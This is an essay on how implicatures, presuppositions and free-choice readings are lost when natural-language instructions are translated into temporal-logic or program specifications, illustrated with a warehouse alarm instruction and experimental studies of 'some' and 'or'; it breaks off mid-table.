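# Losing pragmatic meaning when human instructions are translated into formal specifications

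## What an instruction conveys and what a formula records

A formal specification states which behaviours of a system are acceptable, in a language with fixed, mechanical semantics. Engineers write one so that a machine can check a design or program against it, either by running tests or by proving that the program never violates the specification. Most specifications begin as ordinary sentences, such as a clause in a requirements document or a request to a coding assistant. A person or, increasingly, a language model then translates them into the formal language.

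People leave a great deal of what they mean out of ordinary sentences. They count on listeners to infer it from the choice of words, the situation and the likely purpose, and listeners do this so readily that neither side notices. Linguists call the study of this extra meaning pragmatics. When an engineer checks or optimizes a system against a formula, no listener fills in what was left out, so the formula constrains the system only by what the translator wrote down.

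Take a warehouse with four crates, a conveyor and an alarm. The supervisor gives the control software one standing instruction:

> If the alarm sounds, move some of the crates back to the loading bay and stop the conveyor.

A new employee would have little trouble with it. A translator has more.

### The literal formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for verifying programs in 1977, describes behaviours. A behaviour is an endless sequence of states, one for each time step, and in every state each basic statement is either true or false. The warehouse needs six basic statements: *a* (the alarm is sounding), *b1* to *b4* (crate 1 is in the loading bay, and so on for the other three) and *v* (the conveyor is running). The usual connectives join them: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then". LTL adds operators for time:

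- G φ ("always"): φ is true now and at every later step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ is true now or at some later step.
- X φ ("next"): φ is true at the next step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.

Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, uses traffic lights to explain the first three in TLA+, a related specification language. His definition of "eventually" includes the current state, so if the light is already yellow, "eventually the light is yellow" is true and nothing further has to happen.

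A phrase-by-phrase translation of the instruction turns "if" into →, "some of the crates" into a chain of ∨, and "and" into ∧. G goes in front because the instruction applies at all times:

G(a → (F(b1 ∨ b2 ∨ b3 ∨ b4) ∧ F ¬v))

Whenever the alarm is sounding, at least one crate is in the bay then or later, and the conveyor is not running then or later. That looks right. Now consider this behaviour:

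| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounding (a) | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Crate 1 in the bay (b1) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Crates 2 to 4 in the bay | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Conveyor running (v) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The alarm sounds at step 1. Crate 1 is already in the bay, so the first half of the requirement is immediately true. The conveyor pauses for one step and starts again, which makes the second half true. The behaviour therefore satisfies the formula, although nobody has moved a crate and the conveyor is practically still running.

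The formula allows many other behaviours. F sets no deadline, so the crate may arrive arbitrarily late, and it may pass through the bay and out again. If the alarm never stops sounding, the formula requires the conveyor to pause infinitely often but doesn't limit how long it runs between pauses. If the alarm never sounds, every behaviour satisfies the formula vacuously, meaning only because the situation it describes does not arise. Suppose an engineer tunes the control software for throughput, with this formula as the only constraint. Carrying crates and standing still both reduce throughput, so the one-step pause is close to the best available solution, and the search will tend to find it even when the software is working correctly.

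### Four kinds of content

The things missing from the formula are of different kinds, and a translator has different grounds for putting each of them back.

One statement *entails* another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts", which entails that the knave did something illegal. An instruction is neither true nor false, but it can be said to entail whatever holds in every case of obeying it. Nobody can obey "move some of the crates" while leaving every crate where it is. So when the literal formula counts a crate that was already in the bay, the mistake has little to do with hints or unspoken wishes. The supervisor said "move", but the formula records only where a crate is, so it omits part of the instruction's literal meaning even though it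 has a symbol for each phrase. For crate 1 the repair is F(¬b1 ∧ X b1), which means that at some step the crate is out of the bay and at the next step it is in.

An *implicature* is something a speaker conveys without saying it, leaving the listener to infer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* opens with an example in which Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she answers that she has to work. She means that she is not going, though her sentence does not mean that. Other implicatures accompany a particular form of words in many settings. For example, someone who says that some athletes smoke will usually convey that not all of them do. Strictly, the term applies only when a speaker says that something is the case. The same entry excludes imperatives for that reason but notes that what people express through them is similar in many important ways.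 Applying the idea to instructions is therefore an extension, though a natural one.

A *presupposition* is something the speaker takes for granted in using certain words. Someone who says "China has stopped stockpiling metals" takes for granted that China used to stockpile them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "stop" among the triggers of presuppositions, along with "know", "before" and definite descriptions such as "the Prime Minister".

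A *context-dependent reading* needs facts from the situation. "The crates" presumably means the four in this building, but knowing English isn't enough to establish that.

### Grice's principle

The standard account of how listeners reach implicatures comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice (1913–1988). His cooperative principle holds that people in a conversation contribute what its accepted purpose requires and expect others to do the same. Four maxims describe how they do this: speakers say what they believe is true and have grounds for (Quality), give as much information as the purpose needs (Quantity), stay relevant (Relation), and are clear, brief and orderly (Manner). Grice thought these rules applied to any sensible joint work. For example, if Jane is helping Kelly build a house, Jane hands Kelly a hammer and not a tennis racket.

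The listener works out what the supervisor means roughly as follows. She said to stop the conveyor when the alarm sounds, and there is no reason to think she is being unhelpful or talking at random. A pause of one step would do nothing about whatever set off the alarm, so her request makes sense only if she wants the conveyor to stay off for a while. She knows that her listener can see this and has done nothing to block the thought, so the listener concludes that this is what she means.

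This account is persuasive as an explanation after the fact, but it has serious trouble as a procedure for producing implicatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the objections at length, and the best known is overgeneration. Grice's followers derive "not all athletes smoke" from "some athletes smoke" by observing that "all" would have been more informative, so a cooperative speaker who avoided it must think it false. But "several athletes smoke" is also more informative, so the same reasoning would yield "not several", which hardly anyone concludes from "some". The reasoning can also lead to the conclusion that the speaker does not know whether all athletes smoke, and in some conversations people do understand it that way.

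A second objection is that the principle rarely singles out one meaning. A supervisor could be cooperating whether she wants the conveyor off until the alarm ends or until she has inspected it herself. Critics also point out that speakers often don't cooperate, as when a defendant answers a prosecutor. This matters less for instructions, because someone who gives an instruction normally wants the listener to carry it out as meant. The first two objections do apply to instructions. Grice's principle gives a translator reason to expect unstated content and a way to argue for a proposed reading, but it doesn't provide a list of what to write down. Making that list requires evidence about what people actually infer.

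### Two tests for sorting the content

Two tests help to tell entailments, implicatures and presuppositions apart. The cancellation test adds a denial of the content in question and asks whether the speaker now sounds as if she is contradicting herself or talking nonsense. "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do" is fine, so "not all" was an implicature. The negation test puts the original sentence in the negative and asks whether the content is still there. "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" no longer conveys that the knave broke the law, but it still takes for granted that there is a knave and that there were tarts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the typical pattern, which in simplified form is:

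| | Can the speaker cancel it? | Does it survive negation? |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | no | no |
| Implicature | yes | no |
| Presupposition | no | yes |

The cancellation test works best on the supervisor's plain commands, taken out of the "if" sentence. "Move some of the crates back, or all of them if you like" sounds normal. So does "Stop the conveyor, and start it again straight away", which shows that staying off is not part of the literal meaning of "stop". But "Stop the conveyor, though it isn't running" and "Move the crates back to the bay, though they have never been there" both sound odd.

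The negative version is "If the alarm sounds, you don't have to move any of the crates back to the loading bay or stop the conveyor." Anyone who hears this will still assume that the conveyor will be running when the alarm sounds and that the crates came from the bay. They will no longer infer that some crates should stay put or that there is any hurry.

| What the listener takes from the instruction | Where it comes from | Cancellable? | Survives negation? | Kind |
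|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one crate changes place | "move" | no | no | entailment |
| Not all of the crates are to go | "some" | yes | no | implicature |
| Without an alarm, leave things as they are | "if" | yes | no | implicature |
| Crates first, then the conveyor | "and" | yes | no | implicature |
| Act promptly | the purpose of an alarm | yes | no | implicature |
| Keep the conveyor off for as long as the danger lasts | "stop", and the purpose | yes | no | implicature |
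| The conveyor is running when the alarm sounds | "stop" | no | yes | presupposition |
| The crates were in the bay before | "back" | no | yes | presupposition |
| There is an alarm, a bay, a conveyor and a known group of crates | "the" | no | yes | presupposition |
| Which alarm, bay, conveyor and crates these are | the situation | – | – | context-dependent reading |

The order of the two actions is the least certain entry. The encyclopedia article *Conversational Implicature* describes the usual case, in which a sentence joining falling in love and getting married with "and" suggests that the love came first, even though logical "and" allows either order. But when an alarm is ringing, a sensible employee might well stop the conveyor first, because what she knows about alarms outweighs the order of the words. The last entry, which crates count, is the only one that the literal formula deals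 with. The translator made that decision by choosing the symbols b1 to b4, but the formula doesn't show that there was a decision to make.

Neither test is decisive. "You don't have to stop the conveyor; it isn't running" makes sense, but the negated instruction no longer presupposes that the conveyor is running. The table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this, since speakers can cancel a presupposition when its trigger is under a negation, an "if" or a question, but normally cannot otherwise. Writers of instructions routinely use this, as in "Stop the conveyor if it is running", which doesn't assume that the conveyor is running. Some inferences survive negation but few other constructions. "The pie isn't tasty" suggests that the speaker has tried it, whereas "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not. The encyclopedia therefore recommends trying several such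 constructions. A question is easy to add when testing an instruction: "Should I stop the conveyor if the alarm sounds?"

Cancellation is also an imperfect test, because cancelling an implicature looks much like explaining which sense of an ambiguous sentence one had in mind. For example, "Jane will visit France or Germany this summer; indeed, she will drive through both" is acceptable, which suggests that "not both" is an implicature of "or". But some hold that English "or" has two senses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives evidence on each side. Grice himself did not treat passing the cancellation test as proof of an implicature.

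### What the speaker left to the listener

The supervisor also did not say which crates to move or by what route. She probably has no hidden intention to recover on either point. These are delegated choices, details that a speaker leaves out because any reasonable option will do.

Delegated choices and expected inferences are both left unsaid, so the wording of an instruction doesn't distinguish them. We can roughly tell them apart by imagining how the speaker would react to the outcome. The supervisor says "fine" when she hears that the robot moved crates 2 and 3, and she would have said the same about crates 1 and 4. But when she hears that the conveyor stopped for one step and then started again, she says that this is not what she meant.

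Programming offers clearer examples. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, considers the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reading keeps a single copy of each number and gives [1, 2, 3, 4], while the other removes every number that occurs more than once and gives [1, 3, 4]. The words permit both, but a user who wants one will reject the other, so the user has not left the choice to the programmer. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, discusses a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common. When the shared elements are 4 and 5, [4, 5] and [5, 4] are equally acceptable, so the programmer can choose the order.

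A translator can go wrong in both directions, then. In the literal formula, b1 ∨ b2 ∨ b3 ∨ b4 correctly leaves the choice of crates open, as the supervisor did. A translator who wrote F b1 to be definite would have removed that choice, forbidding the robot to respond with crates 2 and 3 alone.

### Too weak and too strong

Let S be the set of behaviours that satisfy the specification, and I the set that the speaker intends to allow, including every acceptable way of settling the delegated choices. The specification is right when S = I. It is *too weak* if S contains a behaviour that is not in I, and *too strong* if I contains a behaviour that is not in S.

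The literal formula is too weak, since the one-step pause is in S but not in I. Replacing F ¬v with F G ¬v, "eventually the conveyor is off for good", rules out the behaviour in the table, where the conveyor runs forever after its pause. But it also requires the conveyor to shut down permanently at some point after an alarm. This prevents the staff from using the conveyor indefinitely and restarting it after each all-clear, which the supervisor surely meant to allow. The repaired formula is therefore too strong, and it is also still too weak, because the crate that was in the bay all along satisfies the other half. It can be both because the set of behaviours it allows and the set the supervisor intended can overlap while each contains behaviours the other lacks.

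Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, apply the same terms to a small program, using input-output pairs instead of sequences of states. The program should return the largest index at which an element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such index. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] the correct answer is 1, counting from zero. One candidate formula accepts every correct answer but is too weak, because it also accepts −1 for this list. A buggy program that scans backwards and stops before checking index 1 returns −1 and passes. Another candidate requires the result to be an index where the list goes down, which is too strong because it rejects the correct answer −1 for a list that never does.

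Lahiri and Dai et al. both grade specifications as "sound" and "complete", but they use the words in opposite senses.

| | Every behaviour the specification allows is intended (not too weak) | Every intended behaviour is allowed (not too strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Lahiri | complete | sound |
| Dai and colleagues | sound | complete |

A reader who applies one paper's definitions to the other will mistake a specification that lets bugs through for one that rejects good programs. The terms "too weak" and "too strong" avoid this confusion.

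The picture of two sets idealizes the set of intended behaviours. A formula settles whether each possible behaviour belongs to S, but the supervisor has probably never asked herself what should happen if the alarm goes off while a robot is halfway out of the bay with a crate. Dai and colleagues assume that every informal specification has a definite set of intended behaviours, and that for ambiguous text it is the set the user has in mind. This overstates how definite the user's intentions are in unusual situations, but it does little harm in the cases that matter most, where she would recognize the failure at once.

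### Cheap proofs and the intent gap

Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. It has always existed in software engineering, but Lahiri argues that machine-written code makes it worse. The code arrives faster than people can review it, and it looks right, so its errors are harder to spot than those in hand-written code. Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, says that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months.

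Formal proof seems like the natural remedy, but until recently it required too much expert work for most projects. Verified systems such as the seL4 operating system kernel took many person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

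The source of the specifications matters as much as the number of proofs. The researchers began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET, they converted these tests automatically into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no crash occurs for 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It is very safe to assume that people want a library not to crash, so this project could largely avoid the intent gap. But not crashing is a weak property by itself, because a library can return the wrong answer to every call without crashing.

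Beyond such properties, somebody has to write down what the program is for. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and modelling, and that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They write for a company that sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in the point, but Lahiri had already shown the problem in practice in the 2024 paper. GPT-4's specification for the shared-elements function required that every element of the result occur in both arrays and that the result contain no duplicates. Human reviewers gave this specification their highest label, "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification does not require the shared elements to appear. A prover would correctly certify that function, and it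 would also accept a postcondition consisting only of the word "true".

Checking a program against a specification is mechanical, and machines are getting very good at it, but a specification can't be checked mechanically against the intention behind it, because that intention isn't written down. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Tests and second translations can supply evidence, but in the conveyor example only the supervisor knows whether she meant a one-step pause.

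## Formalizing "some", "or" and lists

Suppose a colleague looks into the loading bay and reports, "Some of the crates are in the bay." Many listeners would conclude that at least one crate is not. Linguists call this a *scalar implicature*, because "some" and "all" belong to a scale of increasing strength and the speaker chose the weaker word. Chemla and Bott (2014), in *Processing inferences at the semantics/pragmatics frontier*, give the usual derivation in four steps. For the crates it goes like this:

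1. The literal meaning is that at least one crate is in the bay.
2. "All of the crates are in the bay" is more informative. Whenever it is true the "some" sentence is true as well, but not the other way round.
3. Other things being equal, a cooperative speaker would have chosen the more informative sentence.
4. Something stopped her, presumably that it is false.

The word "presumably" hides an assumption. If K φ means "the speaker knows that φ", the first three steps support only ¬K(all): she doesn't know that all of the crates are there. That would also be true if she had seen two crates through a half-open door. To reach K(¬all), the listener has to assume that she knows whether all of them are there, or K(all) ∨ K(¬all). Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, make the same assumption when they describe the speaker as cooperative and well informed. This assumption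 often fails in technical documents. If a technician has tested three sensors out of ten and writes "some of the sensors failed", the formula derived from this should not imply that at least one sensor works.

### The exhaustification operator

Linguists often write the strengthening as an operator, exh. Applying it to a sentence S means asserting S and denying each alternative that S does not entail:

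exh(S) = S ∧ ¬A₁ ∧ ¬A₂ ∧ …, where A₁, A₂, … are the alternatives that S does not entail

For the colleague's report, S is b1 ∨ b2 ∨ b3 ∨ b4 and the alternative is b1 ∧ b2 ∧ b3 ∧ b4, so the strengthened reading is

(b1 ∨ b2 ∨ b3 ∨ b4) ∧ ¬(b1 ∧ b2 ∧ b3 ∧ b4)

Four crates can be in or out of the bay in 16 ways. The literal meaning of "some" excludes the empty bay, which leaves 15, and exh also excludes the full bay, which leaves 14. If "most" is an alternative too, and most of four means three or more, only the 10 arrangements with one or two crates in the bay remain. The result depends on the list of alternatives, which exh doesn't provide.

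Some more informative expressions must be kept off the scale. "Some but not all of the crates are in the bay" is more informative than the "some" sentence, but denying it would leave only the possibility that all of them are there. van Tiel, Pankratz and Sun (2019), in *Scales and scalarity*, follow the linguist Laurence Horn in requiring that the two expressions set the same kind of bound. "Some" and "all" each set a minimum, whereas "some but not all" also sets a maximum. They also exclude "several", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of overgeneration, because they consider it no more informative than "some". That seems doubtful, since nobody would call one crate "several".

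### Why "move some" doesn't mean "leave some"

The same reasoning gives a weaker result for commands, such as the supervisor's instruction. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, writes O φ for "φ is required" and P φ for "φ is permitted". In the standard version, O φ is true when φ holds in every acceptable course of action, and P φ is true when φ holds in at least one. So ¬O φ is equivalent to P ¬φ, which means that if something isn't required, leaving it undone is permitted.

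"Move some of the crates" is O(some), and its alternative "Move all of the crates" is O(all). Applying exh gives

O(some) ∧ ¬O(all)

In words, you must move some of them and you need not move all of them. "You must not move all of them" would be O(¬all), which doesn't follow. To conclude that, the listener would have to assume O(all) ∨ O(¬all), that the supervisor has either required or forbidden moving every crate. This corresponds to the assumption that a speaker is informed, but it is much less plausible. The crates are either all in the bay or not, whether or not anyone knows which, while a supervisor may not mind how many the robot moves beyond the first. The entry for "some" in the earlier table, "Not all of the crates are to go", can be read either way, but only "need not" follows from "some".

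Let m1 stand for crate 1 arriving in the bay, ¬b1 ∧ X b1, and likewise for the others. The crate half of the instruction is then

G(a → F(m1 ∨ m2 ∨ m3 ∨ m4))

A translator who has learned that "some" means "not all" might add

G(a → ¬(F m1 ∧ F m2 ∧ F m3 ∧ F m4))

This makes the specification too strong. It forbids the robot to clear all four crates during an alarm, even though the supervisor might well welcome that. Because F has no deadline, it also requires that after any alarm at least one crate never enters the bay again. If the robot moves crates 1 and 2 into the bay on Monday and the staff bring in 3 and 4 on Friday, they have violated the specification.

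"You need not move all of them" can't go into the formula. An LTL formula accepts or rejects one behaviour at a time, but "need not" concerns the whole set of acceptable behaviours and requires that at least one of them leaves a crate behind. The translator can still check the draft against it, using a tool to find out whether any behaviour satisfies the specification while the alarm sounds and some crate stays put. The formula with ∨ passes this check, but one with ∧ would fail because it requires every crate to arrive.

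Sometimes it is right to read "some" as "must not take all". A guest who is told "Take some of the biscuits" and empties the plate has misunderstood. But the guest should know to leave some because other people want biscuits too, and the word "some" isn't enough on its own to set that limit. Before writing an upper limit, a translator should look for a similar reason, such as the production line needing one crate to stay within reach.

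### How often people infer "not all"

The main experiments test statements, so they don't measure how often people draw the inference from commands, but they show that it is unreliable even where the theory fits best. Bott and Noveck asked people to judge sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", which is true if "some" means "some and possibly all" and false if it means "some but not all". In their first experiment, they told participants which reading to use, and people were slower and less accurate with "some but not all". A second experiment, in which both readings required the same response, confirmed this. In the third, participants chose their own reading, and Chemla and Bott put the delay for "not all" answers at about 600 milliseconds. In the fourth, 28% of answers reflected the "not all" reading when participants had 900 milliseconds to respond, and 44% did when they had 3,000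 milliseconds. If people inferred "not all" automatically and then had to cancel it to reach the literal meaning, they should have given more "not all" answers when they had less time.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the delay. Bott, Bailey and Grodner (2012), in *Distinguishing speed from accuracy in scalar implicatures*, controlled when people answered and found that neither caution alone nor the explicit phrase "only some" accounted for the extra time. Van Tiel and colleagues found no such delay for "low" and "scarce", whose implicatures are positive, and attribute the delay to the difficulty of processing negative information such as "not all". Ronderos and Noveck (2023), in *Slowdowns in scalar implicature processing*, found that the delay faded during a session and returned when they introduced a second speaker, which suggests that people spend part of the extra time working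 out what this speaker is trying to tell them.

For translation, how people interpret a sentence matters more than how quickly they do it. Bull-Morales, Noveck and Bott (2026), in *Most pragmatic responses to underinformative some-statements are associated with scalar implicatures*, ran three experiments with 52, 103 and 100 participants and no time limit. Between 58% and 66% of the answers to the elephant-type sentences were "true", the literal answer. When asked what the sentence meant after answering "false", participants chose "some but not all" 74% of the time in the first experiment and 68% in the second, so "false" is a reasonable but imperfect sign of the implicature. *Some Differences in Some* sorted participants into those who consistently read "some" as "not all", those who consistently read it literally, and those who switched. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about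 the same draft without either making a mistake.

In 2016, Bob van Tiel and three co-authors tested 43 pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "some" and "all". They showed people a statement with the weaker word and asked whether they would infer that the stronger one was false. The rate of inference ranged from 4% to 100% across pairs, according to Aparicio and Ronai (2024). Few people inferred "not happy" from "content" or "not exhausted" from "tired", while almost everyone inferred "not free" from "cheap" and "not all" from "some". Ronai and Xiang (2022) report that rates are higher when the stronger word names an endpoint, as "all" and "free" do. Aparicio and Ronai (2025) showed in *Scalar implicature rates vary within and across adjectival scales* that the rate varies even for a single pair of adjectives.

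"Some" scored near 100% in that study, but under half in sentences like "Some elephants are mammals". The difference in tasks probably explains most of the gap. Asking people outright whether "all" is false draws their attention to that alternative, whereas "Some elephants are mammals" is an odd thing to say. *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate* found that the measured rate also depends on how many answers people can choose from. A translation tool should not use any of these percentages directly as the probability that a user means "not all".

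The best evidence on ordinary use comes from Degen (2015), in *Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures using corpora*. Degen took 1,363 utterances containing "some" from recorded telephone conversations. The 243 raters read utterances with the preceding dialogue, compared each with a version that had "but not all" inserted, and scored the similarity in meaning from 1 (very different) to 7 (the same). If "not all" were a default, most scores should have been high. The mean was 3.9, with 44.7% of ratings above the midpoint and 46.6% below it. "I sold some of them" averaged 6.8, and "That would take some planning" 1.4. A low score can also mean that the inserted words sound wrong, as they do in "some, but not all, planning", so the method probably understates the inference in places. But scores still varied sensibly with wording. "Some of" averaged 5 and "some" without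 "of" 3.5, presumably because "some of the crates" points to a known group that the listener can divide.

### Under negation and inside "if"

Consider a different instruction: "If some of the crates are damp, sound the alarm." Let d1 to d4 mean that each crate is damp. The literal formula is

G((d1 ∨ d2 ∨ d3 ∨ d4) → a)

The alternative is "If all of the crates are damp, sound the alarm." This time the "some" sentence is the stronger one, because an alarm that sounds whenever at least one crate is damp also sounds when all four are. The literal sentence entails its alternative, so exh has nothing to deny and the implicature disappears. A translator who still replaces "some" with "some but not all" gets an alarm that may stay silent when every crate is damp:

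G(((d1 ∨ d2 ∨ d3 ∨ d4) ∧ ¬(d1 ∧ d2 ∧ d3 ∧ d4)) → a)

Negation reverses strength in the same way. If it is false that some crates are damp, then none are, but if it is false that some but not all are damp, then all of them may be. Negation can also create an implicature on the opposite scale. Van Tiel and colleagues note that "I did not eat all of the pie" suggests that the speaker ate some of it, since "I ate none" would have been more informative. Likewise, someone who says "Don't move all of the crates" probably expects a few to be moved, although moving none would comply with the instruction.

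These are tendencies, and evidence from natural speech is thin. In a random sample of 50 of Degen's utterances, only two had "some" in an environment that blocks or reverses the strengthening. Both were yes/no questions, and both scored above average. A contrast can also bring "not all" back inside an "if", as in "If some of the crates are damp, call me; if all of them are, call the fire brigade." Here "some" has to exclude "all", or someone who found all the crates damp would have to make both calls. Linguists who think that "not all" attaches to the word by convention, a position that *Embedded implicatures?!?* calls conventionalism, can explain such readings more easily than Grice can. A translator can't always render "some" as "at least one", which is wrong in this example, or as "some but not all", which is wrong when "If some of the crates are damp, call me" stands alone.

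In the supervisor's instruction "some" comes after the condition, so the "if" doesn't remove its implicature. (Whether people hear that "if" as "only if" is a separate matter.)

### Inclusive and exclusive "or"

"Or" is weaker than "and", just as "some" is weaker than "all". The literal meaning of "p or q" is inclusive, p ∨ q, and denying the stronger alternative "p and q" gives the exclusive reading, (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬(p ∧ q). In Bott and Noveck's example, Peter asks whether Cheryl and Tony are both coming to dinner. Jill answers, "We are going to have Cheryl or Tony", and Peter can conclude that they are not both coming.

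In commands, "or" again implies only that doing both is not required. "Notify the fire officer or the site manager" doesn't forbid notifying both. If it were written with an exclusive "or", a program that sent both messages would fail its check. Exclusive "or" also doesn't mean "exactly one" in longer lists. Programming languages and logics usually define it for two statements, and p ⊕ q ⊕ r is true when exactly one or all three of the statements are true. Someone who means "exactly one" has to write that out. The exclusive reading is worse still under negation. "Don't open valve 1 or valve 2" forbids opening either, but the negation of an exclusive "or" allows opening both.

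The simple definition of exh has a problem with "or". "p" and "q" on their own are also more informative than "p or q", but denying both contradicts the original sentence, and denying just one would be arbitrary. Linguists therefore deny only the alternatives they can exclude without a contradiction or an arbitrary choice, which here means denying only "p and q".

### Free choice and Ross's paradox

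"You may take crate 1 or crate 2" normally means that each crate is allowed. This inference is called *free choice*, and it isn't valid in standard deontic logic. With p for taking crate 1 and q for taking crate 2, P(p ∨ q) means only that at least one acceptable course of action includes taking one of them. It is equivalent to P p ∨ P q, which is true even when crate 1 is allowed and crate 2 is forbidden.

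Simply adding the missing rule, P(p ∨ q) → P p ∧ P q, would make any permission imply every other. P p already entails P(p ∨ q), because a course of action that includes p also includes p or q. The new rule would then yield P q, and since q can be any action, a robot permitted to take crate 1 would be permitted to do anything.

In 1941, the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross noticed a similar oddity about obligation. If you ought to post a letter, then by standard deontic logic you ought to post it or burn it, since posting it makes "you post it or burn it" true. Yet few people would accept that "Post the letter or burn it" follows from "Post the letter", because "or" suggests that burning it would be an acceptable way to comply.

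"The letter is posted" entails "The letter is posted or burned", but a system built to the second, weaker formula may burn the letter. To show that a rewritten specification allows no new behaviours, one therefore has to prove that the new specification entails the old one. A proof in the other direction doesn't show that the new specification is safe to use.

One of the three main repairs for free choice keeps the standard logic and treats free choice as an implicature. This also deals with Ross's paradox. The inference is valid, but it sounds wrong because listeners add that each option is acceptable. Chemla and Bott show how the implicature arises. The alternatives P p and P q can't both be false, so the listener first strengthens them to "only crate 1 is allowed" (P p ∧ ¬P q) and "only crate 2 is allowed" (P q ∧ ¬P p). The listener then denies both strengthened alternatives. At least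 one crate is allowed and neither is the only one allowed, so both are allowed. This repair also explains why free choice can be cancelled, as in "You may take crate 1 or crate 2, but I can't remember which."

Another repair changes "or" so that it lists options and the permission applies to each. The last repair changes "may", reading "you may do p" as "if you do p, you break no rule". Free choice then follows, because "if you do p or q, you break no rule" is equivalent to "if you do p, you break no rule, and if you do q, you break no rule". But both repairs need additions to handle negation. "You may not take crate 1 or crate 2" forbids taking either crate, while negating "each crate is allowed" implies only that at least one is forbidden. The implicature account gives the correct reading without any additions.

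Chemla and Bott tested that account. If free choice takes two rounds of implicature, people should be at least as slow to reach it as they are to reach "not all". Participants read that the Earth was about to be destroyed, and that engineers could save man-made objects and zoologists could save living creatures. They then judged sentences such as "Beverly-the-engineer is allowed to save a hammer or a lion", which is true when read literally but false when read with free choice.

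In the first experiment, with 44 participants after exclusions, 66% of answers reflected free choice. Those answers were on average 104 milliseconds faster than the literal ones. The difference was not significant, but the confidence interval ruled out a delay of more than 87 milliseconds, far less than the delay of about 600 milliseconds for "not all". In the second experiment, feedback trained one group to use the free choice reading and another to use the literal one, and the free choice group was significantly faster. The third experiment tested free choice and "not all" on the same people, and only "not all" was slower than control sentences.

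The authors conclude that free choice is not an ordinary scalar implicature. Their results count against any theory in which each round of implicature takes extra time. But if negative information causes the delay for "not all", as van Tiel and colleagues argue, listeners might derive free choice in the same way and still do it quickly, because its conclusion is positive.

Whatever its source, free choice is reliable enough that a translator should preserve it, and how to do so depends on who chooses. In "The robot may use aisle 1 or aisle 2", the controller chooses, so a controller that always uses aisle 1 is fine. In "Customers may pay by card or in cash", the customer chooses, so the machine must accept both. Let c mean that the machine accepts cards and k that it accepts cash. A machine that never takes cash can satisfy the phrase-by-phrase translation G(c ∨ k), so the correct formula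 is G(c ∧ k).

### Lists and the meaning of "the"

If someone asks which crates are damp and hears "1 and 3", they will infer by exhaustification that 2 and 4 are dry. Literally, the answer means that every listed crate is damp, and the implicature adds the converse, that every damp crate is listed. Formalizing the answer as a one-way implication from "listed" to "damp" omits the converse.

GPT-4's specification for the shared elements of two arrays, the one that an empty list satisfies, had the same shape. The task, in the programming language Dafny, was to "find the shared elements", and the main condition was

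for every x: x ∈ result → (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)

Lahiri shows that replacing → with ↔ (in Dafny, `==>` with `<==>`) repairs the specification, since every shared element must then appear in the output. Lahiri found the flaw by substituting wrong answers for right ones and counting how many the specification rejected. For arrays whose shared elements are 4 and 5, the flawed specification rejected [6] but accepted [4] alone and [5] alone. It scored 0.6, while precise specifications in the same set usually scored above 0.66.

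The cancellation test suggests that the missing half is part of the prompt's literal meaning, not an implicature as with the damp crates. "Find the shared elements, but leave one of them out" sounds like a change of mind. "The" with a plural noun normally refers to the whole group that fits the description, so a program that returns only [4] hasn't found the shared elements. If the prompt had said "find shared elements", without "the", returning [4] would have been literally correct and completeness would have been at most an implicature.

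GPT-4 did write down the other half, that nothing else appears in the result, but this is closer to an implicature because the speaker can cancel it. She can say "Pick up the red balls, and a blue one too if you like" without contradicting herself, so "the red balls" doesn't exclude other balls. She couldn't have cancelled the half that GPT-4 left out.

Lahiri found similar gaps in two more specifications that reviewers had also labelled "strong". One, for removing the elements of one array from another, also let the empty list pass. The other, for the maximum difference between two elements of a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference. A program that returned a million for a list of small numbers would pass, even though no two elements differ by a million.

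Replacing "the" with "all" everywhere isn't safe either. "Don't move the crates" forbids moving any of them, but with "all" it can be formalized as ¬(m1 ∧ m2 ∧ m3 ∧ m4), which still allows the robot to move three of the four.

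## Formalizing "if", "when" and "unless"

The literal formula for the supervisor's instruction uses → for "if" and puts F before each action. These choices settle two matters that "if" leaves open. The arrow makes the alarm *sufficient* but not *necessary* for stopping the conveyor, so the conveyor may also stop without an alarm. F lets the response come at any later step, although the supervisor might have wanted it at once.

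### Six formulas for one sentence

If A is the condition and B the result, the two choices give six formulas:

| When the result comes | A is only sufficient | A is also necessary |
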